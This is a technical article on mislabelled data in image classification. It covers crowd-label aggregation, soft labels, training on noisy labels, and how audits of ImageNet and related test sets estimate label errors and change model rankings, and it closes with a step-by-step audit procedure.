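Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so that always giving the same label is wrong 90% of the time. Annotators who disagree with each other 18% of the time get a weight of 0.8. A classifier that disagrees with the majority 9% of the time gets a weight of 0.9, which rises to 1.08 if images have 1.44 labels on average. If an image's only annotator says "cat" while the classifier gives 90% to dog and 5% to cat, the weighted average is 52% for dog and 41% for cat. CROWDLAB then changes the label to "dog" but gives it a low score, which marks the image as one to check. If a second annotator also says "cat", the average becomes 56% for cat and 37% for dog.

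Goh and colleagues report that this approach gives better labels than Dawid and Skene's method on real images with several annotators. They work at Cleanlab, the company that publishes the software. The classifier can correct one person's slip by comparing similar images, but it learned from the same annotators, so where most of them confuse two classes, it will tend to confirm their mistake.

### Soft labels

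A dataset can also keep the annotators' disagreement by using soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each class. Training needs almost no change. The gradient is still the prediction minus the label, with the shares in place of 1 and 0. If a network gives 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to ship, and 60% of annotators said "cat" and 40% "dog", the gradients are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. The training step slightly lowers the score for cat, even though most annotators chose it, because the network's prediction of 0.7 is higher than the annotators' share of 0.6.

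Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes per image, to test this. They used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, partly because people disagree more about blurry pictures. Each of the 2,571 crowd workers labelled 200 images for $1.50, so all the votes for one image cost about 39 cents. Peterson and colleagues then trained eight network designs on the soft labels and, for comparison, on the ordinary labels of the same images.

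| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, ordinary labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Related but different classes, such as zebras for "horse" | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The loss improved more than the accuracy. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, and accuracy does not measure confidence.

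More recent work supports the finding about confidence. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on CIFAR-10H and two text datasets. Networks trained on soft labels were at least as accurate on all three, and their uncertainty followed the annotators' more closely. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.019 with soft labels and 0.082 with majority labels.

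Averaging the votes into a soft label may be unnecessary. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, networks trained on individual annotators' answers, one at a time, did as well as networks trained on soft labels when each image had its full set of votes, and better when it had only a few. Over many steps, the separate answers move the network's predictions towards the same vote shares as a soft label would. Peterson and colleagues found much the same in 2019, when they drew one random vote per image at each step.

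It is less clear that the votes justify their cost. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) objects that studies of soft labels, including the one on CIFAR-10H, did not compare them systematically with label smoothing. Label smoothing moves a small, fixed share of each label from the recorded class to the others, which also makes a network less confident but needs no extra votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* includes label smoothing, and soft labels matched the annotators' distribution substantially better than it did. But mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and also needs no extra votes, had the highest accuracy, although its confidence was less reliable.

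Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the split among them is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. This is plausible for a blurred picture that could show a cat or a dog, but not for the two snakes, where the photograph shows clearly which snake it is and annotators split because few of them know the difference. A soft label records both kinds of disagreement in the same way.

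### One output for each doctor

Soft labels omit who gave which answer. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) kept this information in a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image again gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time.

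Guan and colleagues trained a network on 126,522 retinal images. Each image had labels from a few doctors at most, and 30 doctors had graded at least 1,000 images. The network has 31 output layers, one for each of these doctors and one for all the others together. The output layers share all the earlier layers, so the network learns what retinas look like from every image, but each image changes only the output layers for the doctors who graded it. For a new image, the network predicts the label each doctor would give and averages these predictions to get its answer.

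This probably helps because each doctor has consistent grading habits. If one doctor tends to call borderline cases "moderate" and another calls them "mild", a network trained on average grades is given different labels for similar images, depending on who graded them. With a separate output for each doctor, the network can learn these habits, which would otherwise look like noise.

To score the network, three retinal specialists graded 3,547 other images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

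| Method | Error on the five grades |
|---|---|
| Train on the doctors' average grade | 23.83% |
| Train on labels corrected for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, plain average | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, weighted average | 20.58% |

The whole gain of 3.25 points amounts to about 115 test images. For the weighted average, Guan and colleagues learned one weight per doctor. They adjusted the weights until the predictions for the doctors who had not graded an image matched the grades of those who had. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help.

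Reliability-corrected labels, similar to Dawid and Skene's, were barely better here than the average of the doctors' opinions. They still reduce those opinions to one label per image before training, which discards the record of who gave which grade. The doctor-by-doctor method needs a dataset that records each annotator's answers and has enough images labelled by each one. No weighting of the 31 outputs can correct a mistake they all share.

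### One label on many images, or several on few

With money for 3,000 votes, a dataset builder can label 3,000 images once or 1,000 images three times. The evidence on which is better for training is mixed. Dorner and Hardt review earlier experiments in which repeated labels helped one type of classifier when the labels were very noisy, but single labels on more examples were better for training language models when the label errors were realistic. They also cite work showing that when annotators often disagree, training on each label separately is better than merging the labels for each example.

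*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) suggests that labels from single votes can improve a classifier. Volunteers and other crowd labellers sorted images from environmental cameras into four classes, and 96% of the images had just one vote. Replacing an older set of 6,147 labelled images with the same number of crowd-labelled ones raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Using all 14,049 crowd-labelled images added another 4.1. The whole labelling campaign took about 55 hours of work.

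Dorner and Hardt prove that the best way to test which of two classifiers is better on a two-class problem is to spend the labeling budget on one label per image. The proof holds for large enough budgets, and a numerical check of nearly five billion combinations of settings found no convincing exception for smaller budgets.

The core of the argument is short. Let one classifier be more accurate than the other by a margin ε, and let annotators be right with probability q. A wrong label counts in favour of the wrong classifier, so the expected lead of the better one shrinks from ε to (2q − 1)ε. Taking a majority of three raises this lead by a factor of

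1 + 2q(1 − q),

which is never more than 1.5. But it also leaves a third as many images, and because chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, the lead would have to grow by √3, or about 1.73, to make up for this.

For example, suppose two classifiers are 70% and 80% accurate, with independent errors, and annotators are right 80% of the time. The better classifier scores higher about 95% of the time with 300 votes on 300 images, and about 89% of the time with 300 votes on 100 images.

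The theorem assumes that annotators label the images that only the better classifier gets right at least as accurately as those that only the worse one gets right. This assumption can fail if the worse classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes, for instance by training on part of the test set. Suppose only classifier A is right on 15% of the images and only classifier B is right on 8%, so A is 7 points more accurate. If annotators correctly label 70% of the images that only A gets right and 90% of those that only B gets right, B scores 0.4 points higher than A on single labels, but A scores 1 point higher than B on the majority of three labels. Dorner and Hardt also assume that differences in difficulty within these two groups of images do not favour voting.

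Single labels can rank classifiers, but they give a poor estimate of how accurate each one is. With two classes and annotators who are right 80% of the time, a perfect classifier would score only about 80%. Repeated labels can also be worthwhile if images are expensive, as medical scans often are. The question is still open for more than two classes, so the theorem does not directly apply to ImageNet.

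A builder can also vary the number of votes per image. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two ways to do this. One is to collect votes on an image until confidence in its label passes a threshold or the number of votes reaches a maximum. The other is to label every image once, then keep adding a vote to whichever image is most uncertain. In the simplest case, two people label an image and a third labels it only if they disagree. For annotators who are right 80% of the time, this gives the same 89.6% accuracy as collecting three votes on every image, but uses an average of 2.32 votes per image.

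### How networks memorise wrong labels

Wrong labels remain after any of these procedures, and a large network can learn them individually. This tends to happen late in training. At the start, correctly labelled cat images all push the network in a similar direction, while randomly mislabelled ones push it towards dog, ship or frog, in directions that largely cancel out. The network therefore learns the common pattern first.

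Once the network confidently predicts the correct classes, wrong labels can contribute more to the gradient than correct ones. *LARP* (2025), a study of data filtering, reports that 17.23% of the labels are wrong in one version of CIFAR-10N, a set of crowd labels for the CIFAR-10 training images. Suppose 17 of 100 such images are mislabelled, and the network gives each image's correct class a probability of 95%. The gradient on the recorded class's score then has size 0.05 for each correctly labelled image and at least 0.95 for each mislabelled one. These sizes add up to about 4 for the 83 correct labels and at least 16 for the 17 wrong ones, so the network can reduce its loss further mainly by memorising the wrong labels.

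The simplest remedy is early stopping. Researchers save the network at intervals during training and keep the version that scores best on the validation set, as Guan and colleagues did. The validation score usually stops rising, or falls, when the network begins to memorise individual mislabelled images, because memorising them does not help it classify new images. Early stopping does not help with systematic errors, because the network learns them early, along with the other consistent patterns.

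A different remedy, loss correction, uses a noise matrix, which is a confusion matrix for the whole dataset, to convert the network's probabilities for the true class into probabilities for the recorded label. It then computes the loss on the converted probabilities. In the earlier example, annotators labelled 60 of 100 sidewinders "horned viper" and 40 "sidewinder". Suppose they always label horned vipers correctly. Without correction, the loss is lowest when the network gives 60% to horned viper. With correction, the loss is lowest when the network gives 100% to sidewinder, because the noise matrix converts that answer into the 60–40 split the annotators produced.

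Finding the matrix is the difficult part. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) learn a matrix for each annotator at the same time as the classifier. The labels alone don't determine a unique solution, because an accurate classifier with confused annotators can fit them as well as a confused classifier with accurate annotators. They therefore add a penalty that favours the least accurate annotators consistent with the labels. They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the model fits the labels perfectly and if annotators, on average, give each label more often to images of its own class than to images of any other. People who cannot tell the two snakes apart fail this condition because they give each name equally often to both species.

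The method also assumes that an annotator's errors depend only on the true class, although people make more mistakes on blurred or distant animals. This may be one reason results vary. Tanno and colleagues report that their method equals or outperforms competing methods, including on real ultrasound images. But when Guan and colleagues added a noise matrix to their doctor-by-doctor network, its error rose from 21.86% to 22.76%.

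Researchers can also drop images with suspect labels or give them less weight. In co-teaching, two networks train together. Each one selects the images in a batch on which its own loss is lowest, and the other trains on those. Early in training, a high loss often indicates a wrong label, and because the two networks start from different random weights, they are less likely to reinforce each other's mistakes. But unusual images with correct labels also have a high loss. Dropping them makes the training set more uniform, as does having strict annotators choose the images.

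Methods also differ in which predictions they use to find images that may be mislabeled. Some, including confident learning, use a network's predictions for images it did not train on. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found that this precaution does not consistently help, and that most other methods did better with predictions for the images the network trained on.

### Results on real human errors

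Experimenters often test these remedies by changing labels at random, which favours methods that assume random errors. CIFAR-10N allows a more realistic test because its mistakes come from people. Three crowd workers labelled each image, and researchers compare the workers' answers with CIFAR-10's official labels. Those are also human labels, and the dataset's creators checked them.

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 40,000 of these images and tested them on the other 10,000. The annotators' answers were right 82% to 83% of the time.

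| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 85.0% |
| Zhang and Sabuncu's less sensitive loss | 86.3% |
| Loss correction with a noise matrix, two versions | 86.7% and 86.8% |
| Co-teaching | 90.0% |

Selecting images worked best here, but not every special method helped, and one scored 84.5%, below ordinary training.

The number of answers collected for each image also matters. In CIFAR-10N, about 17% of the labels are wrong when each comes from one worker, and about 9% are wrong when each is the majority answer of three workers. The same number of answers could instead have labelled three times as many images, with one answer each.

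Once the labels are fairly good, improving them further adds less accuracy. *Step-E* (2025), which presents a method for cleaning data during training, reports 83.9% accuracy with majority labels, 85.3% after cleaning and 85.9% with the official labels. These figures come from a single run, so differences of half a point may be due to chance. Accuracies from different studies are also hard to compare, because the networks and the length of training differ.

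### The adjustment loop

Researchers seldom train a classifier only once. They score it on the validation set, look through the images on which it disagrees with the annotators, change something and train again. What they change depends on what they find:

- If the label is wrong, they correct it and look for the same mistake in the training set.
- If the classifier is wrong about a kind of image that is rare in training, such as kayaks in a class of canoes, they collect more of those images.
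- If both answers are defensible, the classes probably overlap, and a new definition or a merger may help more than new labels.
- If the mistakes have no pattern, they try other settings. Guan and colleagues tested a range of values for the size of the training steps and several other settings. They did this for the simple network as well as for their own designs, so that the comparison would be fair.

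Checking only the labels that a classifier disagrees with makes the classifier seem better than it is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 validation labels are wrong, and that the classifier repeats the wrong label on 30 of these images and gives the true class on 60. It is also right on 790 of the 900 correctly labelled images. Its true accuracy is 85%, but its score against the labels is 82%. If researchers check all 180 disagreements and correct every wrong label among them, the score rises to 88%. This is higher than the true accuracy because the 30 shared mistakes still count as correct. Checking a random sample of the agreements as well would reveal such mistakes.

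The validation score also becomes less trustworthy with repeated use. Suppose 20 versions of a classifier all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes. On 1,000 validation images, chance moves each score by about 1.3 points in either direction, and the best version will score about 82.4% on average. A researcher who picks it gains nothing, because its true accuracy is still 80%. With 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, the best score would be about 80.3%.

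The effect is smaller because versions of the same network make many of the same mistakes. Dorner and Hardt cite the builders of ImageNetV2, who found that classifiers scored lower on the new images but kept almost the same ranking. Later theoretical work attributes the stable ranking to the similarity between classifiers. Competition organisers can limit the problem by revealing a new score only if it is substantially better than the previous best.

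A larger validation set does not help if its labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels. If most annotators labelled sidewinders as horned vipers, tuning on the validation set will select a network that does the same over one that recognises sidewinders. Guan and colleagues partly avoided this by choosing their settings with ordinary doctors' grades but taking the final score from the specialists' consensus. They also removed from the training and validation sets all grades by doctors who had graded test images, so that a network could not score well by imitating those doctors.

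## Finding wrong labels in the test set

ImageNet's organisers checked 1,500 of their test images and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the labels wrong. At that rate, a sample of 1,500 would contain about 180 errors, so chance cannot explain the difference. The choice of images is also unlikely to explain it, since the organisers collected the test and validation sets by the same procedure.

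| What the new annotators saw | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, which matches the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows make up the 12%. Images with several classes make up 33.3% of the set, and most of them have a valid but incomplete label. A test that accepts one answer per image suits only the images in the first row.

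Much of the gap probably comes from the question that annotators answered. ImageNet's workers saw only one class name at a time, whereas the ReImageNet annotators saw the alternatives. A wrong label can look right until the annotator sees a better one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a feather boa labelled "quill" and one of a school bus labelled "passenger car".

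Finding wrong labels also takes knowledge of the subject. The expert who relabelled four classes of the weasel family confirmed between 2% and 68% of the labels, depending on the class, and few crowd workers could have found those errors. The ReImageNet annotators were not wildlife experts either, so they probably missed some errors too, even though they could look up a species and take as long as they liked.

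Revising the class definitions can both raise and lower the number of wrong labels. All 50 ImageNet validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks. These labels, 0.1% of the set, are wrong by the dictionary definition but correct if the class is redefined to fit its images. Volkov and colleagues preferred renaming a class to discarding its images, and renaming tends to make the original labels correct. Their definitions of some other classes may be stricter than those in earlier relabelling projects, which would raise the count. They don't divide the 12% among these causes, but renaming classes should have lowered the error rate, so the question annotators were asked and their knowledge probably explain most of the rise.

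### Letting a classifier choose what to check

Relabelling a whole test set takes a great deal of work. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, avoided most of it by using a classifier to choose the labels that people should check. Their method, confident learning, works in five steps:

1. Collect a network's predictions for images it did not train on. For ImageNet, they took the validation-set predictions of ResNet-50, a standard network that had learned from the training set.
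2. For each class, average the probability that the network gives to that class over all images with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an image as a probable member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability.
4. Make a table of recorded labels against probable classes, and scale each row to the number of images with that label. The share of images off the diagonal is the estimated share of wrong labels.
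5. For each image, subtract the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded label. Flag the images with the lowest results, up to the number estimated in step 4.

The thresholds are lower for classes to which the network usually gives low probabilities, even on images with that label. Suppose it gives "tiger" an average probability of 0.9 on images labelled "tiger", but gives "polecat" an average of only 0.5 on images labelled "polecat". An image labelled "mink" to which the network gives 0.6 for polecat then counts as a probable polecat. An image labelled "tiger cat" with 0.6 for tiger does not count as a probable tiger, because 0.6 is well below the average for tigers.

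The method flagged 5,440 ImageNet images. Five crowd workers saw each image beside examples of its recorded class and of the class the network predicted, and said whether it showed the first class, the second, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded class, which happened for 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the whole set. Most workers chose the predicted class for 1,428 of these, both classes for 597, and neither for 293. The other 598 had no majority.

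The workers judged almost half of the flagged labels to be right. The method tends to flag unusual pictures, such as a runway seen from an aeroplane's cockpit and labelled as an aeroplane. The workers also made mistakes. One image labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a scorpion, but the workers accepted the network's prediction of "scorpion".

The same method found errors in an average of at least 3.3% of the labels across ten datasets of images, text and sound. The error rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles by players of an online game. Paying the workers for all ten datasets cost $1,623.

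The ImageNet figure is a minimum, because the workers reviewed only images that the method had flagged. Northcutt and colleagues therefore asked experts to review one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had flagged images. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, while the crowd workers spent five, and they discussed every disagreement until they reached a decision.

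| Experts' decision | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label is right | 58.7% | 84.0% |
| Other class is right | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both classes are right | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither class is right | 10.6% | 3.7% |

The experts found problems with 160 of the 1,000 unflagged images, which suggests that the true error rate is closer to 20% than to 6%. But this figure includes images for which both classes are right, where the recorded label is incomplete but not wrong. Without them, 28.3% of the flagged labels and 6.9% of the unflagged ones are wrong. Since the method flagged 10.9% of the images, the overall rate is

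0.109 × 28.3% + 0.891 × 6.9% ≈ 9%,

which is much closer to ReImageNet's 12%. About two-thirds of these wrong labels are on images that the method did not flag. One likely reason is that the network learned from labels collected in the same way as the ones it was checking, so it can confirm a systematic error, such as a sidewinder labelled "horned viper".

### Asking about several classes at once

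Beyer and colleagues wanted new labels for the whole validation set. Asking people about all 1,000 classes was impractical, so they used classifiers to draw up a short list of candidates for each image. The lists from 19 classifiers averaged 13 classes. To find a smaller group of classifiers that would suggest nearly as many of the right labels, they had five computer vision experts label 256 images. A group of six classifiers suggested 97.1% of the labels the experts had accepted, with an average of 7.4 candidates per image.

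If all the classifiers agreed with an image's original label, Beyer's team kept that label. This left 24,889 images for people to check. Five crowd workers saw each image with up to eight candidate classes at a time. For each class, they answered "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. The team combined the answers with Dawid and Skene's method, which matched the experts' labels better than a majority vote did. For animals, they counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth worker's answer, because it indirectly drew on specialist websites.

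The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images have none and do not count towards the score. A classifier's answer counts as correct if it is among the image's accepted labels. The original labels score 90.02% by this measure, and two of the classifiers scored slightly higher, at 90.54% and 90.55%.

Higher accuracy on the original labels had also become a weaker sign of higher accuracy on ReaL. An extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

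The class "desktop computer" suggests where some of the difference came from. Most pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet classes too. A program that recognised every object and named one at random would match the original label on 29.9% of these images. Two of the best classifiers matched it on 71.1%. Part of this may be legitimate, since a picture found by searching for "desktop computer" may centre on the computer. But Beyer and colleagues conclude that classifiers had also learned the biases of ImageNet's labelling procedure. The researchers found the same pattern across 253 classes that overlap or often appear together.

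"Are we done with ImageNet?" checked its new ImageNet labels, called ReaL, by showing workers the remaining disagreements between classifiers and labels. The new labels had removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They were no better than the old ones for similar species, which the workers often could not tell apart.

### The mistakes that remained

By 2022 the best classifiers made so few apparent mistakes that a small group could examine each one. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) used 20,000 validation images. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues had collected expert labels for these images two years earlier, with several labels per image where needed. ViT-3B, a very large network, had an accuracy of 96.3% on these labels and made 676 apparent mistakes.

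A panel of five researchers reviewed the 676 disagreements. They consulted a labelling guide, compared other images of the same class and searched the web. In one case, the network had labelled a yellow car "taxi", though only its colour suggested that it was one. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, identified the city and found that its taxis were the same model with the same kind of number plate. Sometimes one member noticed evidence that changed the others' minds, and a simple vote would have missed that evidence.

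The panel decided that in 298 cases the network was right, the answer was unclear, or the expert label was wrong. That left 378 mistakes and raised the network's accuracy to 97.9%. About 41% of the remaining mistakes were major, meaning that anyone who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the network called a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

Of the 378 mistakes, 64% were confusions between similar classes. Another 14% involved things that only resemble an ImageNet class, such as a chinchilla that the network classified as a hamster. Vasudevan and colleagues attributed a further 14% to misleading surroundings. For one picture of a desk with a mouse and a monitor, the network predicted "desktop computer", although no computer was visible.

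"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" takes its title from an image labelled "dough" that a network classified as a bagel. The dough was already shaped like a bagel but was unbaked. More annotators would not settle the correct label, because the class definitions do not specify when dough becomes a bagel.

### Scores with the new labels

With ReImageNet's labels, an answer is correct if it names any class that the annotators recorded for the image, or a class with the same meaning, such as "notebook" for "laptop". Volkov and colleagues compared ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. Five of them are:

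| Model | Kind of model | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Matches images with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

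The multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in text, gain most from the new labels. New labels can lower a classifier's measured accuracy only on images where it had repeated a wrong original label. On other images, they can raise it by correcting the label or adding valid answers. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models, gains almost nothing overall because these increases and decreases nearly cancel out.

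The original labels therefore exaggerate the advantage of classifiers trained on ImageNet. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 18.8 points with the original labels but by only 13.7 with the new ones. Models with similar scores can also change order. EfficientNetV2 is slightly ahead of SigLIP 2 with the original labels and slightly behind with the new ones. Comparisons among networks trained on ImageNet seem more reliable, since Northcutt and colleagues found almost the same ranking of 34 such networks with the original and corrected labels.

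Accepting any valid label makes the test easier but does not explain the smaller lead. EVA-02 still leads GPT-5.4 by 13.7 points on images with a single class. A more serious concern is that the annotators saw other models' suggestions. If they accepted doubtful ones, the new labels would favour models that make similar mistakes. The language models may lose some points because a separate program has to match their written answers with ImageNet's class names.

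### Test sets made of failures

When classifiers do well on a test set, researchers often build a harder one from images that current classifiers get wrong. But a correct answer counts as an error when the image's label is wrong, so this method collects mislabeled images along with hard ones.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ReImageNet to test whether the images that classifiers misclassify in ImageNet's validation set are more likely to have wrong labels. When images on which the annotators were unsure are left out, 11.1% of all labels are wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassifies. Guo also looked at 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, all of which misclassify the same 1,892 images. The annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these images, and 61% of those 1,833 have a wrong label.

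If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of those that pass the selection, and f the share of all images that pass, then the share of wrong labels among the selected images is

πc / f.

The figures imply that all 66 classifiers disagree with the label on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images and 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. These make up about 3.7% of all images. With 11.1% of all images wrongly labelled, roughly 60% of this group has wrong labels (0.111 × 0.21 / 0.037 ≈ 0.6). Each additional classifier may match the label of a correctly labelled image and so remove it from the group. Classifiers match a wrong label less often, unless they have learned the same error.

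Images that more classifiers get wrong are more likely to have wrong labels. Each time Guo halved the number of selected images by requiring more classifiers to fail, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 26% have a correct label but show several objects, and only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of image someone building a hard test set wants.

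The published test set ImageNet-Hard contains many wrong labels. Its builders took images from ImageNet and several related collections, and kept those that the image-and-text model CLIP could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed versions. They removed 2,280 images with doubtful labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo traced 5,646 of the test set's 10,980 images to ImageNet's validation set. ImageNet-Hard lists no correct label for 32% of the 5,464 traced images that have a clear decision in ReImageNet.

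A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how one corrects the test labels. Guo first added the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found and kept the original labels. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then removed the wrong original labels and the images that show no ImageNet class. On the remaining images, the model scored 64.3% with the original labels and 65.3% with the corrected ones. It gained points where it had been right and the label wrong, but lost nearly as many where it had matched a wrong label.

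ImageNet-A is an exception. Its builders selected web images that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, using only 200 of ImageNet's classes. A volunteer working for Guo checked 200 of these images without seeing any model's answers, and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to judge. That rate is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole.

The selection rule tends to collect wrong labels. When Guo applied a version of it to ImageNet's own images of the 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. The released ImageNet-A set is probably cleaner, because people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. But the 10% figure is uncertain, since the volunteer could not decide on 60 images and, in a separate check, accepted four of 14 labels known to be wrong. Volkov and colleagues compared ImageNet-A's labels with answers that two different models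 agreed on, and estimate that at least 5.8% of the labels are wrong.

Guo has not yet released the code or the data for these results, but the main finding does not depend on ReImageNet. Judged by ReaL's labels, 69% of the images that all 66 classifiers fail on are mislabelled. In ImageNetV2, a separate set of images with its own human relabelling, the share is 67%.

Test-set builders can still select images that classifiers get wrong if people check the labels afterwards. Of the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, ReImageNet and ReaL both confirm that the original label is the only correct one for 444. Models that were not used in the selection averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 confirmed ones. The confirmed images are still hard, since the same models averaged 79% on the whole validation set.

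### Reviewing only the disagreements

Many audits check only the labels that a classifier disagrees with, because errors are more common there. As with corrections to a validation set, this favours the classifier, since the wrong labels it repeats still count as correct answers. It can also hide which of two classifiers is better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Classifier A learned from the dataset's own labels and repeats 40 of the wrong ones, while classifier B learned from other data. If the audit checks only the labels A disagrees with, those 40 answers still count as correct, which could put A ahead of B even if B is more accurate.

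- On the 900 correctly labelled images, A is right on 800 and B on 780.
- On the 40 wrong labels that A repeats, B repeats 10 and gives the true class on 30.
- On the other 60 wrong labels, A and B each give the true class on 50 and some third class on 10.

Reviewers correct every wrong label they see.

| Labels reviewed | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 79% |
| Those that A disagrees with | 89% | 84% |
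| Those that A or B disagrees with | 86% | 87% |
| All | 85% | 86% |

B is one point more accurate than A. After a review of A's disagreements with the labels, A still appears to lead by five points, as it did before. A's score is now four points too high, and B's is two points too low because 30 of its correct answers contradict labels that nobody has corrected. Reviewing both classifiers' disagreements puts them in the right order, although the 10 errors they share still raise both scores by a point.

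The audits of ImageNet have this weakness to different degrees. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only the images on which a network disagreed with the existing labels, so their review could hardly lower the network's score. Beyer and colleagues kept 25,111 labels, just over half the set, because their six classifiers agreed with those labels. Six classifiers are less likely to all repeat an error than one is to repeat it alone, and three of the six had also trained on other images. But all six had learned from ImageNet's labels at some stage, so they could all repeat the systematic errors in those labels.

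### When two relabellings disagree

ReImageNet and ReaL often differ on which labels are wrong. Guo compared them on 48,912 images and found that for 86% of them, the two match on whether the original label is wrong. The original label is wrong according to both for 3,008 images, according to only ReImageNet for 2,402, and according to only ReaL for 4,448.

The 86% agreement is high partly because most labels are right. The two sets of annotators would still have agreed on 77% of the images if each had rejected as many labels as it did, but at random. Of the labels that at least one set rejected, both rejected only 31%. The share of wrong labels is 20% if one rejection is enough and 6% if both are needed.

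Some of these differences are mistakes, but others come from different labeling rules. ReaL's workers judged classes that classifiers suggested, and accepted none of the suggestions for 6% of the images. ReImageNet's annotators looked for any object that a viewer notices at once, and they had rewritten many of the class definitions. A label for an object in the corner of a picture, or the label "canoe" for a kayak, can therefore be correct under one set of rules and wrong under the other.

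Some images also don't contain enough information to determine the right label, so no rule about classes can settle them. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on someone's skin. They labelled one "sunscreen" because the woman is on a beach, and judged the other to be body paint because it seems to show a festival, but either judgement could be wrong.

"Wrong" can thus mean that the image shows nothing that fits the class's definition, that it shows something else more prominently, or that a particular group of annotators rejected the label. The sidewinder labelled "horned viper" is wrong in the first sense, because a biologist could identify the snake whatever the annotators thought. Many disputed labels are wrong only in one of the other senses. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rules used to count errors. A finding is more convincing if it holds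 under more than one relabelling, as does the finding that errors are concentrated among failed images.

The choice also affects scores. On the 20,000 images that Shankar and colleagues labelled, EVA-02 scores 96.3% with their labels and 91.2% with ReImageNet's, while GPT-5.4 scores 78.2% and 77.4%. Both relabellings were careful, but EVA-02's lead is about 18 points with the first set of labels and 14 with the second.

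### How to audit a test set

A team that cannot relabel every image can still get a fair estimate of the label error rate and each classifier's accuracy. The following procedure combines methods from these audits.

1. **Write the rules.** Decide whether any visible object counts or only the main one, which class names are equivalent, and what to do with images that show none of the classes. Try the rules on a small batch and expect to revise them.
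2. **Flag the disagreements.** Run all the classifiers to be compared, including at least one that did not learn from the dataset's labels. Flag every image on which any of them disagrees with the recorded label.
3. **Add a random sample of the rest.** Mix these images with the flagged ones, so that reviewers do not know which is which.
4. **Show several candidate classes.** Put the recorded label among them without marking it, and include example pictures. Let reviewers choose several classes, none, or "cannot tell".
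5. **Check the reviewers.** Have at least two people judge each image and discuss their disagreements, and send similar species or products to an expert. Include some images with known answers to measure how many errors the reviewers miss.
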